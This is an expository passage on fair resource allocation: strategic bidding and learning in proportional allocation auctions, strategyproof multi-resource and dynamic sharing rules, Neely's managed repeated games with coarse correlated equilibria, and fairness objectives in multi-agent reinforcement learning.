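For networks with fixed capacities, the three-quarters guarantee still holds if users bid separately for each link, but the rules need a change. Suppose every user crosses two links and the second is larger. The second link can never fill up, so someone is always paying there for capacity they cannot use and would gain by bidding less. But if all bids on that link fell to zero, nobody would get anything, so there is no equilibrium. Johari and Tsitsiklis solve this by letting a user claim capacity for free on any link where nobody else pays.

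### Who gains when everyone holds back

The theorem limits the loss of total utility but not the change in anyone's share. In the parking lot, with four links of capacity 10 and logarithmic utilities, price-taking users give the long flow 2 and each short flow 8. If all five users foresee their effect on prices and bid link by link, the conditions become

1/x₀ = 4μ/(1 − x₀/10) for the long flow, and

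1/xₛ = μ/(1 − xₛ/10) for each short flow.

Since x₀ + xₛ = 10, dividing one condition by the other gives (xₛ/x₀)² = 4. The long flow therefore gets 3.33 and each short flow gets 6.67, which are also the alpha-fair rates for α = 2. The long flow gains because each short flow's user has most of a link and so has more reason to hold back.

Strategic bidding makes the rates more equal both here and in the worst case, where the small users get half of a link that Ana values twice as much as they do. Whether this is fairer depends on why she values it more. If she is just richer, the more equal rates partly answer the objection that Kelly's scheme favours wealth, but if she needs the capacity more, the person with the strongest claim loses some of it.

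### Learning to bid

Users would have to know one another's utilities to calculate the equilibrium. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who know only their own utilities and adjust their bids over repeated rounds.

Their main example is a set of mobile operators that bid for bandwidth on shared infrastructure. An operator with N customers schedules them by proportional fairness. Each customer's rate is proportional to the operator's bandwidth B, so the sum of the logarithms of the rates is N ln B plus a term that doesn't depend on the bid. The operator therefore has a logarithmic utility in the auction.

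To show that the equilibrium is unique, Ben Mazziane and colleagues use a condition that the mathematician J. B. Rosen introduced in 1965. Call the slope of an agent's payoff in its own bid its marginal payoff. The condition requires positive weights rᵢ for which, between any two different lists of bids,

Σ rᵢ × (change in agent i's marginal payoff) × (change in agent i's bid) < 0.

Two equilibria would contradict this. At either one, no agent could gain by moving its bid towards the other, and adding up the resulting inequalities makes the sum zero or more.

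Checking the condition directly means testing a large matrix of second derivatives. Ben Mazziane and colleagues show that it is enough for one expression, which depends on the agents' shares of the resource, to stay below a limit less than 1. If agent i's utility is aᵢ ln x and the weights are 1/aᵢ, this expression is at most

(x₁² + x₂² + …)²,

where xᵢ is agent i's share. The shares are positive and, because the auctioneer holds back a small amount, add up to less than 1, so their squares do too. The aᵢ have dropped out, so the equilibrium is unique however much the agents differ in size. Unlike Hajek and Gopalakrishnan's theorem, this result allows for budget limits.

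With logarithmic utilities, three ways of bidding lead towards this equilibrium if everyone uses the same one:

- Best response: each agent makes the bid that would have been best against the others' bids in the previous round.
- Online gradient descent: each agent moves its bid a little in the direction that would have raised its last payoff. The bids converge if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, even if some agents take larger steps than others.
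- Dual averaging: each agent sets its bid from the sum of all its past marginal payoffs. For a run of T rounds with suitably small fixed steps, the average gap from equilibrium is at most a constant divided by √T.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben both have the utility ln x and start with bids of 1 and 0.2. If each repeatedly chooses the best response to the other's last bid, their next bids are 0.36 and 0.62, then 0.54 and 0.45, then 0.48 and 0.51. The bids approach 0.5 each, half of what price takers would pay. Learning therefore leads to the equilibrium where users bid less than price takers would, and does not recover any total utility lost there.

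The proof for best response requires a minimum bid, which is about 0.12 in this example. In simulations, the method converged even with a minimum far below the required level. With ten identical agents, it came very close to equilibrium in 7 rounds, while gradient descent took 240 and dual averaging took 311, both with fixed steps.

The theorems do not cover groups whose agents use different methods from one another, and in simulations such mixtures often failed to reach the equilibrium. When nine agents used best response and the tenth used gradient descent or dual averaging, the tenth agent's bids kept oscillating. Even so, average long-run payoffs in all the mixtures were between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the equilibrium payoff of 0.655.

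### Lying to the product rule

Teams in a company that share a computing cluster often cannot pay one another, so the scheduler has to rely on what they report. Under the product rule, a team gains nothing by exaggerating the overall strength of its preferences, but it can still gain by misreporting how much it needs of one resource relative to another.

Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Multi-resource fairness*, give an example in which a user gains by overstating her needs. A cluster has one unit of processing power and one unit of memory. At full speed, Ana's job needs half the processing power and all the memory, and Ben's needs all the processing power and half the memory. The proportionally fair allocation runs both jobs at 2/3 of full speed. If Ana claims to need 2/3 of the processing power instead of half, her job runs at 3/4 of full speed and Ben's at 1/2. Her lie makes processing power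 look scarcer, so the rule slows Ben's job, which frees memory for hers. An eighth of the processing power is left idle.

The lie can easily backfire. If Ana claims to need all the processing power, both jobs run at 1/2. If a second job like Ben's is present, her original lie lowers her speed from 2/3 to 1/2. Bonald and Roberts argue that competing jobs change too often for anyone to track them well enough to profit from lying. They found no winning strategy in such conditions and conclude that proportional fairness is as safe in practice as rules that are provably immune to lying. Their argument is reasonable for a busy public cluster, but failing to find a strategy is weak evidence that none exists. A team that runs the same jobs against the same rivals every night could learn by experiment which lies work.

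### Discarding part of each share

A rule is truthful, or strategyproof, if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, observe that without payments no truthful rule can always produce the proportionally fair allocation, even with two people and two goods. Their partial allocation mechanism comes fairly close by throwing some of the goods away. With equal weights for everyone, it works as follows:

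- Find the proportionally fair allocation from everyone's reports.
- For each person, find the allocation that would be proportionally fair if that person were absent.
- Give each person only a fraction f of their share from the first step, where f is the product of the others' utilities in the first allocation divided by the product of their utilities in the second.

The fraction f is smaller the more a person's presence lowers the others' utilities. In the cluster example, Ben's job runs at 2/3 with Ana present and would run at 1 without her, so she keeps 2/3 of her share and her job runs at 4/9. If she tells the lie that worked before, the first step gives her 3/4. But Ben's job then runs at 1/2, so she keeps half of her share and her job runs at 3/8, which is less than 4/9.

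No other lie works either. Ana's final utility is

(her utility × the product of the others' utilities) / (the product of the others' utilities without her).

Her report doesn't affect the denominator. The numerator is the Nash welfare, which the rule maximises if she tells the truth, so she has no reason to lie. The proof requires that a fraction f of a bundle gives a fraction f of its utility, as it does for the jobs in the cluster.

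Kelly's percentage test also gives a lower limit on what people keep. If Ana is removed from the proportionally fair allocation, she loses 100 per cent of her utility, so the percentage gains of the other n − 1 people can total at most 100 per cent. The product of their utilities can therefore rise by at most a factor of (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n−1), which happens when they all gain equally. Each person therefore keeps at least half of their proportionally fair utility when there are two people, 44 per cent when there are three, and more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, however many there are.

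The mechanism discards a lot to keep people honest, sometimes unnecessarily. If Ana and Ben share a single good, it gives each of them a quarter and discards the rest, even though neither could gain by lying if they split it evenly. But no truthful mechanism can do much better across all cases. Cole and colleagues prove that, with n people, none can guarantee everyone more than (n + 1)/(2n) of their proportionally fair utility. This limit is three quarters for two people and approaches half for large groups.

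The discarded goods serve the purpose of a monetary payment, except that nobody receives them. This works only if the organiser actually discards them. Once the reports are in, everyone would be better off if the organiser handed out the remainder, and people who expect that have a reason to lie again.

Another mechanism by Cole and colleagues gives a better guarantee when every good is in high demand, as in Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when citizens bid vouchers for shares in 1,491 firms. If each person has one unit of an artificial currency and every good would cost at least 10 units at market prices, the mechanism is truthful and gives everyone at least 10/11 of their proportionally fair utility. Both results assume that each person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from the separate goods.

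### Dominant resource fairness

Max-min fairness can achieve truthfulness in a single round without discarding anything. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended it to clusters with several resources. A job's dominant resource is the one for which it needs the largest fraction of the total supply. The rule uses water-filling to make the jobs' shares of their dominant resources as equal as possible.

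In the cluster example, memory is Ana's dominant resource and processing power is Ben's, so both jobs run at 2/3, as under proportional fairness. If Ana claims to need 2/3 of the processing power, the processing power runs out sooner and both jobs stop at 0.6. Her lie hurts Ben but gets her no extra memory, because the rule keeps their dominant shares equal.

The disadvantage is that a job that uses a lot of everything can hold back the others. Suppose one job needs all the memory and a tenth of the processing power to run at full speed, another needs the reverse, and a third needs all of both. Dominant resource fairness runs all three at 0.48 of full speed. Proportional fairness runs the first two at 0.61 and the third at 0.33, for the same reason it gives the long flow in the parking-lot network a low rate. In Bonald and Roberts's simulations, where jobs of these kinds arrived and left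 at random, jobs finished faster under proportional fairness. The difference was largest when one resource was much busier than the other. Jobs that mainly needed the less busy resource then ran considerably faster, and the others hardly slowed down.

### When demands change over time

A rule that is fair and truthful in each round can still be unfair over many rounds. In an example from *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026), three people each contribute one machine to a shared pool. Ana and Ben want two machines in each of three rounds. Cleo wants none in the first two rounds and six in the third. Max-min fairness, applied separately in each round, gives Ana and Ben 1.5 machines each in the first two rounds and everyone one machine in the third. Over the three rounds, Ana and Ben each get 4 and Cleo gets 1, although each of them wanted 6 and Cleo lent her machine twice.

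The obvious remedy is to apply max-min fairness to the running totals, as with the time averages in the last section. Cleo would then get all three machines in the third round, and everyone would end up with 3. But this makes lying profitable. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2021), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, repeat an example from earlier work by Freeman and others, with 8 units to share in each round:

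| Round | Who wants 8 units | Honest reports (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Ana claims to want nothing in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 8, 0 |
| 2 | Ana and Cleo | 2, 0, 6 | 4, 0, 4 |
| 3 | Ana and Ben | 3, 5, 0 | 6, 2, 0 |
| Total | | 9, 9, 6 | 10, 10, 4 |

Ana stays out of the first round, so she enters the second with a lower total and takes two more units from Cleo. In the third round the rule evens out her total with Ben's, so she recovers most of what she gave up. Ben also gains, and the whole loss falls on Cleo.

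Fikioris and colleagues prove that, with one resource, such lies can never raise anyone's total by more than 50 per cent, and they construct cases where the gain approaches 41 per cent. Claiming too much never helps, and claiming too little is risky because the benefit depends on future demand. Ana would have 4 units instead of 6 if the third round never came. With several resources, the gain can be larger, depending on how much the users' needs differ.

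A rule that evens out running totals can also penalise people for using their own resources. Suppose Ana and Ben each own one machine. In the first round Ana uses hers and Ben wants nothing. In the second round both want two machines, so the rule gives Ana 0.5 and Ben 1.5 to even out their totals. Ana ends up with a total of 1.5, but would have had 2 if she had never joined the pool.

Sadok, Campista and Costa proposed a compromise, Stateful Dominant Resource Fairness, in which the effect of past use fades over time. Fikioris and colleagues object that it barely accounts for the past, because a unit of past use never counts for more than a quarter of a unit in any later round.

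Zahedi and Freeman instead track lending. When demand is at least as large as the pool, each person's credit changes by what they contributed minus what they received. A person's fair share in a round is their contribution plus their credit. Nobody may get more than their fair share while someone else gets less than theirs and wants more. In the three-person example, Cleo starts the third round with a credit of 2, so she is entitled to all three machines. In the two-person example, nobody borrowed Ben's idle machine, so he has no credit and each person gets one machine in the second round.

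Credits do not remove the incentive to lie. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats everyone alike can respect credits, avoid waste and be strategyproof over time. Their own rule, LendRecoup, respects credits and avoids waste. It prevents users from getting more in the current round by lying about that round's demand, but a lie can still benefit them later.

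## 2013 and 2014: fair objectives under equilibrium constraints in repeated games

A scheduler can apply a fair rule directly because it decides who gets each slot or machine. In many repeated interactions, participants such as drivers, traders and radio users choose their own actions, and anyone who wants a fair result can only advise them. In a 2013 paper on repeated games, Neely studies how fair the long-run averages can be when every player must have a reason to accept the advice.

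### A manager who can only advise

In Neely's model, players and a game manager interact over many rounds. Each round begins with a random event, such as a change in prices or radio conditions. Each player sees only part of the event, while the manager sees all of it. The manager suggests an action to each player, and then the players act. Each player's utility depends on the event and on all the players' actions. In one example, the players are wireless users and the manager is the access point, which alone knows the state of the channels.

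Before the first round, each player decides whether to take part. Those who take part receive suggestions from the manager and always follow them. A player who refuses gets no suggestions and chooses actions alone. The manager aims to maximise a concave fairness function of the players' time-average utilities, subject to the condition that no player could do better by refusing.

### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

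Leave the random events aside for now, and suppose that in each round the joint action a, which lists one action for every player, occurs with probability p(a). Neely's condition for taking part is that, for every player i and every action b,

Σ p(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ p(a) uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ),

where (b, a₋ᵢ) is the joint action a with player i's own action replaced by b. The left side is what player i gets by following the manager. The right side is what i would get by refusing and always playing b, while everyone else carries on as before. A distribution that meets this condition is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a concept that Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced in 1978.

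A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, must meet a stricter condition. Each player can reconsider after seeing the manager's suggestion, so the inequality has to hold separately for each suggestion the player might receive. A player can sometimes learn from a suggestion what the others are about to do, which can make disobeying it more tempting.

A Nash equilibrium must satisfy the inequality above, and because the players choose independently, p(a) must also be the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

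The requirement of independence makes the manager's problem much harder. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction every day. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go they crash and get −10 each. In the two Nash equilibria without randomness, one driver always goes and the other always waits. A traffic light that picks who goes at random each day gives both drivers an average of 0.5. This is a correlated equilibrium, since neither driver wants to go when the other has a green light. But it is not a Nash equilibrium, because that would require the drivers to choose independently, and if each independently went half the time, they would crash on a quarter of days.

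A mixture of two Nash equilibria need not be a Nash equilibrium, so the set of Nash equilibria is not convex in general. The sets of correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are convex, because the conditions that define them are linear in the probabilities p(a). Average utilities are also linear in these probabilities, so maximising a concave fairness function of them over either set is a convex problem, like the network problems that Kelly studied.

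### A three-by-two game

Neely compares the three concepts in a small game. If we call the players Ana and Ben, Ana chooses between top, middle and bottom, and Ben between left and right. Each cell gives Ana's utility and then Ben's:

| | Ben plays left | Ben plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana plays top | 2, 50 | 5, 1 |
| Ana plays middle | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
| Ana plays bottom | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |

Ben wants Ana to play top while he plays left, but bottom gives Ana at least as much as top whatever he does, and more if he plays left.

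This game has only one correlated equilibrium. Write TL for the probability of top and left, MR for middle and right, and so on. If the manager suggests top, Ana will switch to bottom if there is any chance that Ben is playing left, so TL must be zero. Four of the other conditions then form a chain:

BL ≤ 3BR ≤ 2MR − 49TR ≤ ⅔ML − 49TR ≤ BL − 49TR.

The chain starts and ends with BL, so TR must be zero and all the inequalities must be equalities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, ML is 0.45, MR is 0.15, BL is 0.30 and BR is 0.10. Ana and Ben produce these probabilities by playing independently, with Ana choosing middle 60 per cent of the time and Ben choosing left 75 per cent of the time, so this is also the only Nash equilibrium. Ana averages 3.5 and Ben 2.4.

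The coarse correlated equilibria allow much more. Their average utilities fill a triangle with corners at the Nash point (3.5, 2.4), (3.5, 9.3) and (3.8773, 3.7914). To reach (3.5, 9.3), the manager suggests top and left in 15 per cent of rounds, middle and left in 60 per cent, middle and right in 15 per cent, and bottom and right in 10 per cent. Ana accepts because she would also average 3.5 if she refused and always played middle or always played bottom.

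However, Ben's high average depends on Ana keeping her word. When the manager suggests top, which happens in about one round in seven, Ana can infer that Ben is about to play left, and she would get 4 instead of 2 by playing middle. If she did this every time, her average would rise to 3.8 and Ben's would fall to 2.1, which is less than he gets in the Nash equilibrium.

### What the product and the minimum choose

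The rest of this comparison is calculated from Neely's figures. Maximizing the sum of logarithms selects (3.5, 9.3), where the product of the utilities is 32.55, compared with 14.70 at (3.8773, 3.7914) and 8.4 at the Nash point. Kelly's percentage test gives the same answer, since moving from (3.5, 9.3) to (3.8773, 3.7914) would raise Ana's utility by 11 per cent and lower Ben's by 59 per cent. Maximizing the minimum utility selects a point near the opposite end of the same edge, where both average about 3.87. Compared with (3.5, 9.3), Ana gains 0.37 units and Ben loses 5.43.

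Dividing all of Ben's payoffs by ten changes only the unit of his utility. The point that maximizes the product stays the same. But Ben is now the worse-off player throughout the triangle, so the point that maximizes the minimum moves to his best corner, (3.5, 9.3) in the old units.

The choice of zero point still affects which outcome maximizes the product, and here the effect is large. At (3.5, 9.3), Ana gets no more than she would without a manager, and Ben gets the whole benefit of cooperation. If we follow Nash and measure gains from the outcome without cooperation, (3.5, 2.4), the product is instead largest at about (3.74, 5.85). Ana then gains 0.24 and Ben gains 3.45, half his maximum possible gain.

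Neely's examples use log(1 + u) to avoid the logarithm of zero. This in effect moves each player's zero point to −1, so the units of the payoffs can affect the choice again. In this game, dividing Ben's payoffs by ten doesn't change the choice, but dividing them by a hundred moves it from (3.5, 9.3) to (3.8773, 3.7914). Neely's own illustration, 10 log(1 + u₁) + log(1 + u₂), deliberately gives Ana priority and selects (3.7323, 5.9091).

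### How the manager finds the mixture

With six joint actions and known payoffs, a computer can solve this problem directly. In the general model, the manager doesn't know the probabilities of the random events and has to learn from experience. Neely uses the drift-plus-penalty method, with a target and a virtual queue for each player's utility, and adds queues for the equilibrium conditions.

In the simplest version, where players see no random events, there is one extra queue for each player and each action b:

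new Q = max[old Q + (what b would have earned) − (what the player earned), 0].

The queue measures the player's accumulated regret at not having always played b. In each round the manager picks the joint action that maximises

Σ Zᵢuᵢ + Σ Q × (what the player earns − what b would earn),

where Zᵢ is the queue that compares player i's utility with the target, and the second sum covers every player and every b. If the regret queues grow more slowly than the number of rounds, no fixed action would have beaten taking part in the long run.

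Divided by the method's constant V, the queues act as prices. In the three-by-two game with the sum of log(1 + u) as the objective, these prices settle near 0.22 for Ana's utility and 0.10 for Ben's. The price on Ana's regret is about 1.51 for middle and 0.60 for bottom, and the price on Ben's regret is 1.32 for left. The remaining two prices are zero. These prices give each joint action the following score:

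| Joint action | Weighted utilities | Adjustment for regret | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 5.30 | −3.62 | 1.68 |
| Middle, left | 1.08 | +0.60 | 1.68 |
| Middle, right | 0.83 | +0.85 | 1.68 |
| Bottom, right | 1.11 | +0.57 | 1.68 |
| Bottom, left | 0.96 | −1.51 | −0.55 |
| Top, right | 1.21 | −60.17 | −58.96 |

The first four joint actions tie, and they are the ones the manager mixes to reach (3.5, 9.3). Small changes in the queues break the ties, and the queues stay steady only if each joint action is chosen with the right frequency. Without the adjustment for regret, the manager would choose top and left in every round, and Ana would leave.

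The fairness function of the average targets again comes within B/V of the optimum, but B now also grows with the number of actions. Ben's single payoff of 50 makes B large, about 5,060 by Neely's general formula. With V = 1,000, the possible error is larger than the objective's best value of 3.84, so the guarantee is uninformative. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires a V of about 500,000. The equilibrium conditions hold to within order ε after about 1/ε² rounds.

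When players see random events, a refuser can choose a different action for each observation. A player with three actions and ten possible observations has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such plans, and the conference version of Neely's paper needed a constraint for each one. The later version introduces a variable for each observation, representing the most the player could expect by refusing when it sees that observation. One constraint for each action and observation keeps this variable high enough, and one more constraint compares the player's overall average with the average of these variables. This reduces the 59,049 constraints to 31, and the number now grows linearly with the number of observations.

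This formulation lets a player earn less by taking part than by refusing in some conditions, if it earns more in others. For example, suppose refusing would earn Ben 4 on sunny days and 2 on rainy days, while taking part earns him 3 and 5. If both kinds of day are equally common, he averages 4 by taking part and 3 by refusing. But he would want to refuse on sunny days, so he has to commit to taking part before he sees the weather.

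### Sharing information without losing by it

In the 2013 model, the manager sees the whole random event. In practice, the players may have to supply that information, and they may prefer not to share it. Neely (2014), in *Sharing Information Without Regret in Managed Stochastic Games*, studies this problem in a game where players compete for rewards in different locations.

Suppose a game has two locations. The left one always holds a reward of 2.2. The right one holds 10 with probability 1/5 and 2 otherwise, and only Ben can see which. Ben must go right, Ana can go either way, and they split the reward if they meet. Without Ben's information, Ana would average only 1.8 by going right, so she goes left and averages 2.2, while Ben averages 3.6. If Ben tells her what he sees, she joins him whenever the reward is 10, which raises her average to 2.76 but lowers his to 2.6, so he does better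 by not telling her.

But if the reward at the right location is 10 half the time, sharing information helps them both. Without information, Ana always goes right, and each averages 3. When she is informed, she stays away if the reward there is only 2, and their averages rise to (3.6, 3.5).

In every round, each player tells the manager what it sees and what it would do on its own, which Neely calls its baseline. The manager's suggestions must give every player a long-run average at least as high as if everyone had followed their baselines. Neely uses this standard because the usual equilibrium concepts limit what a player could gain by deviating while the others carry on as before. If Ben stops sharing, the others can't carry on as before, since their actions depended on his information.

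This needs only one extra queue per player, which grows when the baselines would have given that player more utility than the suggestions did. The guarantee holds for any sequence of events and baselines, including baselines that human players choose with no fixed pattern. After t rounds, a player's average utility can fall short of the guaranteed level by at most an amount proportional to √(V/t) when V is large, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. Neely also gives a stricter version, in which the suggestions must match the baselines in every round.

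The choice between these two versions makes a large difference in his examples. The third example is like the second, except that Ben can also go left. The last two columns are calculated from Neely's figures, with the sum of logarithms as the objective:

| Example | Baselines | Promise kept in every round | Promise kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 appears one time in five, Ben must go right | 2.2, 3.6 | 2.2, 3.6 | 2.2, 3.6 |
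| 10 appears half the time, Ben must go right | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3.5 | 3, 4.57 |
| 10 appears half the time, both choose freely | 3.5, 3.6 | 3.5, 3.6 | 4.1, 4.1 |

In the third example, Neely concludes that Ben has no reason to tell Ana what he sees, because he could at best match his 3.6. With a manager and a promise about averages, sharing becomes worthwhile, because Ana and Ben can take turns collecting the large reward while the other collects 2.2, and both average 4.1. The stricter promise rules this out, because whoever gives up the large reward would do worse in that round than under the baselines.

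In the first example, the promise instead protects Ben's advantage. Without it, maximizing the minimum would give each player 2.70 by sending Ana right in most of the rounds when the reward is 10. Whether Ben deserves that protection depends on whether he has a claim to what he knows. He probably does if he paid to find it out, but the case is weaker if he just happens to stand where he can see the reward.

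Players could also lie about their baselines, as they could with any zero point that depends on what people say about themselves. Suppose the manager is maximising the minimum in the first example, and Ana says that on her own she would always go right. The baselines would then give them only 1.8 each, so the promise to Ben would drop from 3.6 to 1.8, and the manager could choose 2.70 each. Ana gains 0.5 by threatening something she wouldn't do.

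### Would the players agree?

Neely draws a general principle from his 2013 example: "All players benefit if non-participants are denied access to the suggestions". His reason is that every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the rule gives the manager more options. This shows that the best fairness score can't fall, but not that every player gains. For example, adding (1.5, 4) to a menu that contains only (2, 2) raises the best product from 4 to 6, but the first player's utility falls from 2 to 1.5. In Neely's own game, Ana gets 3.5 when the product is maximized, with or without the rule.

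Denying advice also works only if a player who has refused it can't overhear the suggestions or work them out. Neely admits that a player who knows the algorithm might gain, because the manager doesn't draw each round's actions independently. When there are no random events, the queues fully determine the suggestions, so Ana could in principle predict Ben's every move. If she refused and Ben's moves stayed the same, she could play middle whenever he played left and bottom whenever he played right, for an average of 4.25 instead of 3.5. Neely suggests running the algorithm in the background and drawing the actual suggestions at random from the long-run frequencies it produces. Ana would then know only how often Ben plays left, and could get no more than 3.5.

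People may also refuse a scheme that would benefit them. *Nash versus coarse correlation* (Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta, 2020) tested this in a laboratory with a two-player game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each player 3. Subjects could accept or reject a device that would choose with equal probability among the payoffs (3, 3), (5, 2) and (2, 5). If both players accept, each can expect 3.33, while a player who refuses when the other accepts can expect at most 2.67. Subjects still tended to reject the device and play the Nash equilibrium. Playing repeatedly with the same partner didn't make them more willing to accept it.

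The same subjects preferred a lottery over 5, 3 and 2 to a guaranteed 3 when no other player was involved, so a simple dislike of risk doesn't explain the result. Georgalos and colleagues suggest that subjects may have disliked unequal outcomes or feared that the other player would refuse. Dislike of unequal outcomes should matter less for an agreement that covers thousands of rounds, since the outcomes even out. Fear of refusal matters just as much, because the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium assumes that everyone else takes part.

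The 2014 scheme requires still more trust, because players hand over their private information and rely on the manager to report honestly what their baselines would have earned. Neely assumes that they will follow the suggestions because they can see their running gains over the baselines. But a player who is beating the baseline may still earn more by disobeying. In the third example, when the manager sends Ana left to collect 2.2, she would expect 3 if she went right instead. By doing so every time, she could raise her average from 4.1 to 4.5 while lowering Ben's.

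### Too many joint actions

The manager's task is hard even though the number of constraints grows linearly, because the manager has to find the best joint action in every round. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. If each player has three actions, two players have 9 joint actions and twenty have about 3.5 billion.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, had already studied a nearly identical problem, finding the correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total or the highest minimum utility. Their method adjusts each joint action's total utility using a weight for every tempting deviation, as Neely's manager does with the queues. They show that a computer that can quickly find the joint action with the highest adjusted total can also quickly find the best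 equilibrium. This works, for example, when each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate games with neighbours and the network of neighbours has no loops.

A fast way to find a good coarse correlated equilibrium is unlikely to exist for games in general. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, proved that it is NP-hard even to find one better than the worst, whether equilibria are judged by the players' total utility or by the minimum. A fast method would also solve a huge class of problems for which no fast method is known.

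The proof starts from a game in which it is hard to tell whether any joint action reaches a certain total payoff. It divides each joint action's total equally among the players and gives every player the extra option of opting out. A player who opts out alone gets an equal share of the target total, and if everyone opts out, each player gets a small payoff. Everyone opting out is the worst equilibrium. Any better equilibrium must sometimes use a joint action that reaches the target, since otherwise some player would prefer to opt out. Deciding whether a better equilibrium exists is therefore at least as hard as the original problem.

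Simple learning rules quickly lead players to an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, but Barman and Ligett's result means that no fast procedure can find a good one in every game. Neely's bounds apply to the number of rounds, not to the time the manager needs to choose an action in each round.

### Threats of punishment

In the standard theory of repeated games, players can sustain cooperation without a manager. According to the folk theorems, players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any feasible average utilities that give each player more than the others could hold that player down to. In the simplest proof, everyone follows a plan, and if somebody deviates, the others punish that player forever.

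In the 2014 paper, Neely calls this threat a "sham" because real people adapt to events and will not spend their lives punishing somebody. Game theorists reply with subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires that carrying out a threat be in the players' interest when the time comes. Punishments of limited length can often meet this condition. Neely objects that such punishments can be attached to almost any strategy, and that players find the resulting plans hard to interpret. He thinks a person would prefer a direct comparison with one reasonable alternative.

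His own three-by-two game shows what this choice gives up. Suppose Ana always plays top, and Ben plays left in one round out of 13 and right in the rest. Both then average 4.77, while the highest minimum average under any coarse correlated equilibrium is about 3.87. If Ben plays left when he should play right, he gains 49 at once, but the two players then return to the Nash equilibrium, where he averages 2.4. He loses 2.37 per round, which cancels his gain after 21 rounds. Threats can raise the product of the averages even further. If Ben plays left half the time, Ana averages 3.5 and Ben 25.5, although Ana then gains nothing over the Nash equilibrium and has little reason to keep to the plan.

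The punishment here is just the end of cooperation, so nobody has to devote a lifetime to revenge. Once both players are back at the Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. James Friedman proved in 1971 that patient players can use this threat to sustain any feasible averages that are better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium of the single round. Neely's objection is much stronger when the punishers have to hurt themselves, as a driver would by crashing into anyone who had once jumped a red light. In his Nobel lecture, Aumann argued that people need not calculate such strategies, because norms that evolved over millennia can lead them to an equilibrium.

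Folk theorems allow many outcomes, which limits their power to predict behaviour but is useful for choosing a fair outcome, since a fairness function can select one of them. Punishment is difficult in practice because players must notice a deviation and agree on who was responsible, which may be impossible if they see only their own payoffs. Neely's manager, by contrast, only has to withhold advice.

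Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, describe two extremes of an intermediary's power. At one extreme, the intermediary can only withdraw coordination, which is enough to sustain the coarse correlated equilibria. At the other, it can turn all the other players against a deviator and so sustain any distribution that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee alone.

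The 2013 and 2014 constraints allow very different outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. That would be the only option for Neely's 2013 manager, whichever fairness function it used. The 2014 manager could suggest cooperation, since 3 is better than a baseline of 1. But either player could then get 4 by ignoring the suggestion, so cooperating would be worthwhile only if players feared future punishment.

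Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg think it can be good for an intermediary to have nothing to choose. They are concerned with cartels, bidding rings and platforms that steer sellers towards higher prices, and they look for rules under which no intermediary could arrange such cooperation. A manager who maximised the product of two sellers' profits might share the gains from price-fixing very fairly between them, but their customers would pay higher prices, and a fairness function of the players' utilities doesn't include the customers' utilities.

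## 2019 to 2026: fair objectives for learning agents

Neely's manager can work out each player's utility from every joint action. A reinforcement learning agent starts without this knowledge. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state of its surroundings. The usual aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards often counting for less.

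When an agent's actions affect several people, the reward can be a list with one number for each person. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argued for maximising a fair welfare function of such lists, as schedulers already did. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery company whose agent maximises completed deliveries and neglects some districts. When the engineers raise the reward for those districts, the agent starts neglecting others.

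### Why the agent needs a memory

Suppose there are two prizes, each worth 1. The first goes to Ana or Ben with equal probability, and the agent decides who gets the second. The objective is the sum, over the two people, of ln(1 + the person's total). If Ana won the first prize, giving the second to Ben scores 2 ln 2 = 1.386, and giving it to Ana scores ln 3 = 1.099. If Ben won the first prize, the scores are swapped.

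Standard methods attach a fixed reward to each action in each state and add up the rewards. No fixed rewards work here, because giving Ana the second prize must be the better choice after one first-round result and the worse choice after the other. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) makes the same point about concave objectives in general. Any agent that ignores the first round scores 1.242 on average. The loss can be much larger with more people. In an example by Fan and colleagues with n people, an agent with memory gets a geometric mean of 1, while one without memory gets at most 1/n in expectation.

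The usual remedy is to include each person's total so far in the state, as one method in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) does. The drawback is the number of states, since ten people with totals between 0 and 100 have about 10²⁰ possible combinations. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older rewards less weight, much as the ratio rule for base stations does in its averages. The totals then stay within a fixed range however long the agent runs.

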